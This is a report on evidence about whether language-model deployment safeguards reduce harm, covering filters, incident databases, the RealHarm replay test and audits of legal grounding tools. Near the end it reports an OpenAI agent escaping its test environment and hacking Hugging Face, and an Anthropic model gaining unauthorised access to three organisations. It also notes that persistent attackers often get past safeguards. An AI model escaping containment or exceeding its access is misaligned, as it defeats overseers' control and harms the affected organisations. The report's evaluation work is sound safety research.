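# Do deployment safeguards for language models reduce harm? The evidence

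## What a deployment safeguard is and what counts as reducing harm

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and so do many tools that law firms, hospitals and schools use. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). Models sometimes give wrong or dangerous answers, and some users want help with things that would hurt other people, so companies and institutions add safeguards. A deployment safeguard is any measure added to a model in use, or to the way people use it, to prevent harm.

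Developers also work on the model itself, for instance by removing dangerous material from its training data or by training it to refuse certain requests. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an overview of current practice from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, separates these model-level measures from deployment-level ones like monitoring and access control. The distinction matters for measurement because a model may refuse a dangerous request even without deployment safeguards, and a safeguard's effect is only what it adds to those refusals.

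### The main safeguards

A review gate is a point at which a person must approve something before it takes effect. In output review, a person approves a single output, as when a nurse corrects the dose in a model's draft reply to a patient before sending it. In release review, people approve a new version of the model, as when a bank's staff test an updated customer chatbot before it replaces the old one. The largest developers also review releases. OpenAI's framework for severe risks, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether the safeguards for a planned deployment are sufficient. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research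 synthesis with more than 100 expert contributors, lists this bias among the main limits on human oversight, along with the speed at which people can make decisions.

Grounding means making a model answer from source documents, usually with citations, so that it relies less on what it learned in training. An airline's assistant might look up the current baggage rules and link to the paragraph it used. The common technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for passages relevant to the question and inserts them into the prompt before the model answers.

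A filter is a separate program that scans prompts or outputs and blocks or flags those it scores as harmful. Vendors also sell filters as guardrails, classifiers or moderation systems. A school's homework helper might use one to block requests for explicit material. The operator has to choose a cut-off score. A stricter cut-off catches more harmful requests but also causes more over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing legitimate requests, such as a crime novelist's question about how a poison works.

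A safety prompt is a cheaper safeguard, made up of standing instructions that tell the model to behave cautiously. A pharmacy, for example, might instruct its chatbot to send every question about children's doses to a pharmacist. Usage policies are written rules about what people may use a model for. Providers set them for their users, and employers set them for their staff. A provider might forbid threatening messages and close the accounts of people who write them, while an accountancy firm might tell employees never to paste client records into a public chatbot.

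Most products combine several of these, a practice known as defence-in-depth. The value of each safeguard therefore depends on the others. For example, a filter used with a cautious safety prompt has fewer harmful outputs to catch than the same filter used alone.

### From a request to an injury

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can combine two medicines. The answer is a mistaken yes, and he takes both and ends up in hospital. This chain of harm has four links: a request, an output, a person's action and an injury. Injury here includes lost money, a lost court case and psychological damage, and the injured person need not be the user. For example, a client is harmed when their lawyer relies on a citation that a chatbot invented. The chain is sometimes shorter, as when a fake intimate image of a real person does damage once it circulates, whether or not anyone believes it.

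Safeguards act at different points in the chain from request to harm. A usage policy targets the request, grounding and safety prompts target the output, and output review targets the step between the output and its consequences. All of them exist to prevent the harm at the end of the chain, but most testing stops well before that point.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) give the fullest count in *Measuring What Matters*. They collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers that proposed ways to assess whether an AI system meets an ethical principle, and sorted the measures by the part of the system they examine. Of these, 57.3% examine the model, 42.6% the output, and 25.4% the interaction between a user and an output, with some examining more than one part. They also distinguished a hazard (a condition that could lead to harm) from the harm a person experiences. For example, the share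 of offensive sentences in a model's output measures a hazard. They found no case in the collection where anyone had empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced.

Their database search covered papers published up to August 2023, and nearly half of the measures concern fairness, so the results show what the field tends to measure and are only indirect evidence about filters or review gates. Other work describes the same tendency. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divided evaluation into three layers (what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and its effects on society) and found that existing tests clustered in the first. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) still described most safety evaluations as tests of isolated prompts and responses, whose scores often fail to predict how a deployed system performs. This is probably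 because a developer can score outputs in an afternoon, whereas the actions and injuries happen in other people's homes and workplaces.

### Harm averted: a worked example

Judging whether a safeguard reduces harm means estimating its counterfactual impact, the difference between the harm that occurred with it and the harm that would have occurred without it. This requires a base rate, which is how often the harmful event happens with no safeguard in place, and a denominator, which is the number of uses among which the incidents occurred. It also requires some idea of displacement, which is the movement of harmful activity to another product, site or method when one is restricted.

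The numbers in this example are all invented. A chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 0.1% would produce a harmful output. A filter stops 80% of those outputs. Of the people who receive a harmful output, 30% act on it, and 10% of those actions cause an injury. Half of the people whom the filter blocks find the same material elsewhere, then act on it and cause injuries at the same rates.

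| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| People who get the harmful content from the chatbot | 1,000 | 200 |
| People who get it elsewhere after a block | 0 | 400 |
| People who act on it | 300 | 180 |
| Injuries | 30 | 18 |

The filter averts 12 injuries. As a formula:

injuries averted = N × h × b × a × i × (1 − d)

N is the number of conversations, h is the share that would produce a harmful output, and b is the share of those outputs that the filter blocks. a is the share of recipients who act, i is the share of actions that cause injury, and d is the share of blocked people who find the content elsewhere. With the numbers above, 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 12.

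So a filter with the headline "80% blocked" has cut injuries by 40%. The 80% can also describe the cut in injuries that the chatbot adds. If half of all 1,000 people would have found the content elsewhere had the chatbot never existed, then 15 of the 30 injuries would have happened anyway. The unfiltered chatbot adds the other 15, and the filter prevents 12 of those, which is 80%. The 40% is the right figure for someone who wants to know how many people are still getting hurt, while someone deciding whether to release a product cares about the harm it adds. Bengio and colleagues call this added harm "marginal risk" when discussing models that anyone can download. Reviewers using OpenAI's framework are also meant to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models.

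The formula also assumes that the people the filter blocks are as dangerous, or as endangered, as the people it misses. Suppose instead that the 200 who get through are more determined, and 90% of them act, while only 15% of the other 800 would have acted without the filter. The average is still 30% and the block rate is still 80%, but the filter now averts 6 injuries.

Determined people also try more than once. If a filter stops 80% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about an 89% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn and providers close accounts, but persistence clearly improves the odds of success. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

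The filter also does harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it wrongly blocks 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, or 4,995, and that one in a thousand of these people suffers an injury that the answer would have prevented. For example, someone asks about the signs of an overdose, gets a refusal and waits too long to call an ambulance. That is about 5 injuries, which reduces the net benefit from 12 to 7. If displacement were 90% instead of 50%, the filter would avert only 2.4 injuries while still causing 5, so people would be safer without it, even though the headline result would be the same.

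Developers could attempt this sort of calculation with real inputs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical company might do it for large-scale misuse by novices. The company pays a red team, people who try to make the system misbehave, and records how many harmful requests each member gets answered per hour of effort. It then estimates the risk with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one. The extra hours of effort that safeguards require lower the risk because some would-be attackers give up. The method calculates the difference in risk between having the protected assistant and having no assistant. The same estimates would also give the safeguards' own impact, which is the difference in risk between the unprotected and protected versions. The method's weak point is its inputs,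 some of which come from surveys of experts because nobody has watched a large number of novices attempt a catastrophe.

### How much of the chain each kind of evidence observes

The evidence on safeguards comes in roughly six kinds. The table ranks them from the least of the chain observed to the most.

| Evidence | What researchers observe | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Outputs for a fixed list of prompts | That real requests resemble the list, and everything after the output |
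| Red-teaming | Outputs that people obtain when they try to defeat the safeguard | How many real users try as hard, and what they do next |
| Replay test | How a safeguard handles recorded failures from the past | That a block would have ended the matter |
| Incident count | Injuries that somebody reported | The denominator, and the number of injuries without the safeguard |
| Before-and-after comparison | Rates of an outcome on either side of a change | That nothing else changed at the same time |
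| Randomised trial | Outcomes in groups that chance assigned to have the safeguard or go without | That the result holds outside the trial |

Benchmarks rank lowest partly because they can miss harms even in a model's output. The list of harms has to be drawn up in advance, and Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that attackers, human or automated, who work within the list will not find a harm missing from it. Gaikwad found that a current model, given non-English prompts, produced harms that English benchmarks missed. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output also varies with the interface and with access to web search, so a test through the programming interface can misrepresent how the phone app behaves.

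Red-teaming accounts for attackers' effort and ingenuity, which a fixed list of prompts cannot, but a successful attack still shows only what the model will output. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes going a step closer to harm by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can accomplish with the model than with other resources such as web search.

An incident count measures injuries directly but may reveal very little about the safeguard's effect. In the invented example, an observer with perfect information would count 18 injuries with the filter running, but that count is equally consistent with the filter having prevented 12 others or none. Before-and-after comparisons and trials rank higher because they compare outcomes with and without the safeguard. Trials provide the better comparison because chance alone decides who gets the safeguard. The ranking reflects what each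 method can observe at its best. Injuries at 30 per million are too rare for a trial of ordinary size to count, so researchers may instead measure an earlier link in the causal chain, such as errors in a document or what people say they intend to do.

Strong evidence of this kind is scarce. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues name "limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across diverse real-world uses" as a key challenge for policymakers. They also rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse risk. The two judgements are easier to reconcile if the rating rests mostly on how filters affect outputs. In the 2025 edition's update on safeguards, they attribute the gap in evidence partly to how quickly developers change their models and products, which makes it hard for researchers to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic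 data on them.

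## Incident databases and a replay of real failures through safety filters

Incident databases record harm that somebody noticed and described in public. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. It covers alleged harms and near-harms involving any kind of AI, including chatbots, delivery robots and facial recognition. Volunteers send in links, mostly to news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe a new incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors sent in articles they had come across without looking for incidents.

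The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents with software instead of volunteers. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles from around the world into events, and language models sort the AI-related ones into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly follow) and unrelated news. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to create a new entry, so a lawsuit over an old death can be counted as a second incident. The hazard category is very broad, and in early December 2026 the hazards in the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included Tesla's plans for self-driving cars and a speech by the head of MI6 about AI risks.

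A third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and label each incident by cause, type of risk and severity. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently labelled ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The best model matched the reviewers' level of agreement on all five sets of labels after the team rewrote its instructions. However, the team had tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents, and the reviewers disagreed about severity so often that their agreement was an easy standard to match.

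The AI Incident Database has 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, according to AI Index figures reported by the security blog RockCyber. The closest figure for 2026 is the number of entries editors have added, which includes some older events, such as a wrongful arrest from 2021. Entry numbers in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) indicate that editors added 257 between February and July, 148 of them in the last three months. The OECD monitor is much larger, with about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, up from 14,530 when Mengesha and colleagues checked earlier in the year.

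### What a rising count leaves open

Neither rise can show whether safeguards work, partly because many of the recorded incidents have nothing to do with safeguards on chatbots. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 57% of incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors, and across the whole dataset the most common type of system makes deepfake videos. Atherton classified only 11 of the 148 summer entries as involving chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. Another 19 concern false material in formal records such as legal filings, though a separate database tracks only fabricated court citations.

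Each entry also adds one to the total, however much harm it covers. One of the summer entries covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned over harmless images. Another covers a Florida couple whom scammers reportedly tried to cheat with a fake picture of their missing puppy.

Even a clean count of comparable events would mix three things together, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Written as a formula:

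recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

A safeguard is supposed to lower harm per use. Suppose that use of AI tripled between 2024 and 2025 while the share of harms reaching the database stayed the same. A 55% rise in incidents would then mean that harm per use had roughly halved. If use had grown by only 20%, the same rise would mean that harm per use had increased by about 30%. This is the denominator problem, and nothing in the database distinguishes the two cases.

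The share of harms that reach a database also varies. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it, and then an editor has to pick up the report and judge that it fits the database's definition. If half of the remaining harms were lost at each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would be entered. The losses are also uneven. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture dramatic, English-language events with a vocal victim, and to miss slow or diffuse harm such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes.

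Editors' interests also change. Atherton says the summer batch has a cluster of entries from Kosovo because election coverage there prompted a search of older local press reports, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. Press attention can also raise the total number of recorded incidents. The OECD notes on its monitor's front page that incidents seem to be getting more attention, though they have declined as a proportion of all AI news.

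A company that discovers its chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice gains little by announcing it and may invite a lawsuit. Disclosure can also make harm appear to be increasing. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, the estimated number of such conversations rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

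Prevented harm, like the 12 averted injuries in the invented example, usually goes unrecorded, but databases sometimes count it as an incident. In December 2026, for example, the OECD monitor listed a romance scam in Taiwan in which bank staff and police recognised AI-generated photographs and stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm for those self-harm conversations. They combined estimates of ChatGPT's users, its market share and OpenAI's published test results, and arrived at these figures for the US:

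| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

So total harm rose while harm per conversation fell, and the researchers class the trend as "mitigating", with a probability of about 59%. Their approach is a sensible way to organise the question, but it is weak evidence that safeguards worked. The fall in the last row comes entirely from OpenAI's scores for successive models on difficult test conversations, which the researchers applied to every chatbot on the market. Multiplying a benchmark result by the number of users gives a sense of scale, but it does not measure what happened to those users. The estimate also counts bad responses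 as harm, and nobody knows how many of the 4 million led to an injury.

### Crashes per mile

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls driverless cars the one area of AI where the problem of missing denominators largely disappears. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and the cars log how far they drive, so anyone with both numbers can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies, cities or years. If crashes rise from 20 in 10 million miles to 30 in 30 million, the crash rate has halved, but a newspaper reader would see only that crashes had gone up. Crash rates for human drivers also give a rough idea of what would have happened without the driverless cars.

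Language models have no obvious equivalent of a mile. Santoro considers three options for AI in hospitals. Counting every model output would include hundreds per patient that no clinician looks at. Counting every decision in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation would be more meaningful, but most electronic health records do not mark those decisions. Counting every patient visit during which an AI system was running is easier, but treats a trivial use the same as a decisive one. For a chatbot, the unit might be a message, a conversation or a user. The choice matters because someone in a crisis who talks to a chatbot every night for a month would count as one user but thirty conversations.

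The companies have these numbers and could publish them, but a rate alone would not show that a safeguard had caused a change. Santoro makes this point about medicine, where even a reliable rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision would have to be compared with the rate in unassisted care.

### RealHarm: replaying 68 public failures

Incident records are more directly useful when they include the original conversation, because researchers can run it through a filter and see whether the filter flags it. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with ten filters in *RealHarm*. They work at Giskard, which sells testing for AI systems and so could benefit if the filters are found inadequate.

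The researchers reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites. They kept only text conversations with chatbots in real use that were credibly documented, with all or much of the wording public. The conversation also had to be one that could harm the organisation running the chatbot. Sixty-eight conversations qualified, including one in which Meta's BlenderBot told a user that a Dutch politician was a terrorist.

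The team then made a corrected version of each conversation. GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's replies, the researchers edited them by hand, and the user's messages stayed the same. A good filter should flag the original but not the corrected version, which is hard because both deal with the same sensitive subject.

The researchers also gave three general language models a written list of hazards and asked them to act as safety filters. These models appear at the bottom of the table.

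| System | Real failures flagged (of 68) | Corrected twins flagged (of 68) | False positive rate as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) | 40% |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) | 15% |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) | 46% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) | 33% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) | 3% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) | 29% |
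| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) | 40% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) | 33% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 | 0% |
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o with hazard list | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hazard list | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with hazard list | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) | 4% |

The published false positive rates in the last column need correcting because they divide false alarms by all the alarms the filter raised. A false positive rate normally means the share of harmless cases that a filter flags, and the harmless cases here are the 68 twins. By that definition, LLM Guard flagged 51% of the conversations in which the chatbot had done nothing wrong.

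The general-purpose moderation services from OpenAI, Perspective and Azure caught between 10% and 49% of the failures and almost never raised a false alarm. Most of the specialised filters caught more but were much worse at telling the originals from their twins. Lakera flagged 38 originals and 33 twins, so it was probably reacting mainly to something the two versions had in common, such as the user's messages. The scoring also somewhat favoured filters that cannot read a whole conversation. In the originals, a flag on either side's messages counted as a catch, but in the twins the researchers checked only the chatbot's messages. Flagging a user's question could therefore count as a catch in the original without counting as a false alarm in the twin.

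Misinformation is the main reason for the low scores. It makes up a third of the hazards in Le Jeune and colleagues' collection, but most filters screen for hateful, sexual or violent language, or for attempts to hijack the chatbot, and a false statement may contain none of these. In one incident the researchers discuss, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a discount that did not exist. No filter could recognise that error without access to the airline's rules. Many of the filters also checked messages one at a time, so they missed problems that only emerge over several turns.

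The general language models did better, probably because they have more factual knowledge and could take the whole conversation as input. The hazard list must also have helped, because it included invented facts and unauthorised promises, which ordinary moderation services do not treat as violations. But Le Jeune and colleagues had derived the list from these same incidents, so it fitted the test unusually well. Many of the failures were also famous, and the models' training data may have included accounts of them. A company that wrote its own hazard list and met new failures should expect a lower score.

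False alarms matter more in real use than in this test, where half of the conversations were bad. For the invented chatbot with 1,000 harmful outputs in a million conversations, a filter with Azure's rates would catch about 485 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flag about 14,700 harmless conversations, or 30 false alarms for each real catch. The true ratio would surely be better, because the twins are hard cases and most people make ordinary requests, such as for help with recipes or spreadsheets. But 68 examples are too few to show how much better, since even zero false alarms in 68 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

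### From "would have flagged" to "would have prevented"

Le Jeune and colleagues ask how many documented incidents a state-of-the-art filter would have prevented, but their test measures how many it would have flagged. In the formula for injuries averted, a replay test estimates only b, the share of harmful outputs that the filter blocks.

Whether flagging a bad answer would have prevented the harm depends on the kind of harm. In 87% of the cases, the main harm was damage to the deploying organisation's reputation. For these, it is fairly safe to infer that flagging would have prevented the harm, provided that the operator sets the filter to block answers before the user sees them, because the user would then have no embarrassing answer to screenshot. The inference is weaker for the 15% of incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues attribute to intentional abuse. Someone who is trying to make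 a car dealer's chatbot promise something absurd will reword the request after a refusal. For someone in distress, whether a blocked reply is an improvement depends on what the chatbot offers instead.

The 87% also shows that RealHarm has little to do with injuries. The researchers chose cases by harm to the organisation, and only 5% of the hazards involve misguiding a vulnerable person. A filter could do well on RealHarm without affecting the number of people who get hurt.

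Publicity distorts the sample further. A conversation is available for replay only if it got past any safeguards the chatbot already had and someone then published it. If a product's filter stops 90 of every 100 harmful outputs, only the other 10 can become news, and the same filter will catch none of them on replay. So a replay test can badly underrate a filter that is already in wide use. But the failures that go viral tend to be blatant, like Microsoft's Tay denying the Holocaust, and are easier to catch than a slightly wrong dose. Replay tests can therefore also overrate a filter, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

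The percentages are also out of date, because the filters and models are from early 2025 or before, and Tay is from 2016. A filter built on a current model would very likely catch more. The weakest results occurred because a filter with no access to the facts, or no instruction to check them, lets polite falsehoods through. That limitation should also apply to newer filters.

### What adverse-event reporting would add

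Medicine has an older system for learning about harm after a product's release. Drug companies must tell regulators about any serious suspected side effect they learn of, even if the press hasn't covered it. These reports are incomplete and don't show how many people took the drug, so regulators use them to spot suspicious patterns and then check those patterns against prescription data or patient records.

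A similar system for AI would remove the dependence on journalists. It would be most useful for judging safeguards if each report listed the product and version, the safeguards switched on and what happened to the person, and if companies also disclosed how much people used the product over the same period. Analysts could then compare rates of harm before and after a company introduced a filter, though other changes and displacement would still complicate the comparison.

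The laws now in force fall well short of this. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

The other duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. It was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which the law firm Pinsent Masons lists as including incident reporting. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

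The first test of the rules concerns AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Over the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Act may not have required the report OpenAI filed, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, formal investigations could open in December 2026, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

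In the US, California already requires a handful of frontier developers to report incidents, and New York will from January 2027. Both laws are limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific reporting duty as of May 2026, and they note that neither the EU nor the two states require anyone to publish the reports. The injury to the man who ends up in hospital after a chatbot wrongly tells him he can take his two medicines together falls far below the American thresholds. His case would enter a public database only if someone wrote about it.

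## Grounding in legal research tools: an audit and a randomised trial

The filters in the replay test missed Air Canada's invented discount because they had no access to the airline's rules. Grounding addresses this problem by giving the model relevant documents before it answers. Some of the most careful tests of grounding come from law, where judges are finding more and more invented cases in lawyers' filings.

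### How retrieval works and how it fails

If a lawyer asks whether employers in Ohio must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult, an ungrounded model answers from what it learned in training, which may include little about an obscure case and nothing about a recent one. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare this to a closed-book exam, and retrieval-augmented generation to an open-book one.

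The vendor first uses software to convert every passage in its legal database into a list of numbers representing the passage's meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the prompt. The vendor can add new rulings to the database at any time, whereas retraining a model is expensive, as Johnston explains in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*.

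The search can return the wrong document. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Given a bar exam question about negligence in a plane crash, a Thomson Reuters tool retrieved material on bankruptcy and patent cases because the question mentioned a motion to dismiss. Finding the right source in law often requires working out the legal issue, which may be what the lawyer wanted help with.

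The model can also misread the right document. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' full rights to what they made in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited says only that the company being sued had announced such a policy.

An answer can cite a real source that does not support it, and a lawyer who checks only that the source exists would miss the error. For example, LexisNexis's tool gave a rule for when police may search a car for a driver's documents and linked to a real California case that had overturned that rule.

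### The 2024 audit

Magesh and colleagues tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The two companies dominate legal research in the US, and both had promoted grounding as a remedy for false answers. One Thomson Reuters executive said it reduced them "to nearly zero".

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so that they could not later favour the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or the date, for example because courts in different regions disagree. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight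 that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

Three people with legal expertise scored the answers by hand. They labelled an answer hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave correct information without citations. A fourth scorer, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original scores for 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

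The last column below leaves out incomplete answers. The published percentages are rounded, so rows may not add up to 100.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it rarely gave a full answer. It searches a collection of articles and guides instead of the law itself, so it often had nothing relevant to retrieve. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated.

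The researchers also put the same questions to GPT-4 without any documents, and it hallucinated 43% of the time, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). If that is the base rate, Lexis+ AI cut hallucinations by about 60% and Westlaw's tool by about 23%. When the two Thomson Reuters tools gave direct answers, those answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

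These reductions are only rough estimates of the effect of grounding. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two comes closest here to testing the same model with and without documents, but nobody outside the company knows what else differs. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to avoid hedging and to cite cases, so that its answers would be comparable with the legal tools'. These instructions left little room for "I don't know" answers and may have raised GPT-4's error rate.

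The tools also seem to have failed for different reasons. The researchers inferred the likely causes from the documents each tool listed as retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61% respectively. Westlaw's tool would therefore probably have gained more from a stronger model, and Lexis+ AI from better search.

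### The vendors' replies and later tests

The first version of the audit left out Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access. The company then complained that they had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not meant for (LawNext, *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). It soon gave them access to the Westlaw product, which did nearly twice as badly as its competitor (LawNext, *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates*, 2024).

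Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy for the way customers use the tool, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). LexisNexis had already publicised the first version of the audit as a win over Thomson Reuters, in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

The 90% and 42% figures could both be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. They say their results do not estimate how often the tools go wrong in everyday use. Only the vendors could estimate that, because only they know what customers ask. The audit still refutes the claim that grounding had solved the problem.

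All of these results come from tests run between March and May 2024, and the vendors have since changed their products. Errors still occur, though. In April 2026, a US appeals court found mistakes in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). We can't tell from one brief how common such mistakes are.

LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a newer comparison. The testing company Vals AI gave 210 research questions to three specialised legal tools, to ChatGPT and to a group of lawyers working without AI. The legal tools scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80% and the lawyers 71%. For the quality of their sources, the legal tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%.

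By late 2025, a specialised legal database seemed to improve citations more than answers. But ChatGPT can search the web, so the test may have compared two kinds of grounding. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex, the other large vendor, withdrew before publication, so the test cannot show whether the tools in the 2024 audit have improved.

Grounding also has fewer errors to prevent as models improve. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* reports that, on one general benchmark, 22% of answers from OpenAI's o3 contained a serious factual mistake, compared with 4.8% of those from the later GPT-5. If an ungrounded model is wrong 5% of the time, grounding can prevent at most 5 errors in every 100 answers.

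### From wrong answers to wrong documents

A lower error rate in a tool's answers does not guarantee fewer errors in the documents that lawyers produce with it. A lawyer can quickly detect an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the claim. Magesh and colleagues argue that these subtler errors may be more dangerous for this reason, and a working link may itself encourage automation bias.

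If lawyers caught 90% of the errors in an ungrounded model's answers, then at GPT-4's error rate of 43%, 4.3% of answers would still contain errors after checking. At Lexis+ AI's error rate of 17%, lawyers would have to catch about 75% of the errors to match that result. If they caught only 70%, 5.1% of answers would still contain errors, slightly more than without grounding. These catch rates are invented, because the audit covered only the tools' answers and not how well lawyers check them.

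### The randomised trial

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, went a step further by examining finished work. They had law students complete six assignments typical of junior lawyers' work, using one of two AI tools or none. The grounded tool, vLex's Vincent AI, retrieves legal sources and links to them. The ungrounded tool was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, a type that works through a problem before answering.

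The published version had 137 participants, according to Clio, which now owns Vincent. The 2025 working paper reported 127, and the team had planned for 153. The participants were second- or third-year law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Both universities and two law firms funded the trial. OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools but no money.

The assignments included an email to a client, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint and a non-disclosure agreement. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), the team's entry in a trial registry, describes the design. A computer divided the students into three groups, and each group rotated through the conditions:

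| Group | Assignments 1 and 4 | Assignments 2 and 5 | Assignments 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | Vincent | o1-preview |
| B | o1-preview | No AI | Vincent |
| C | Vincent | o1-preview | No AI |

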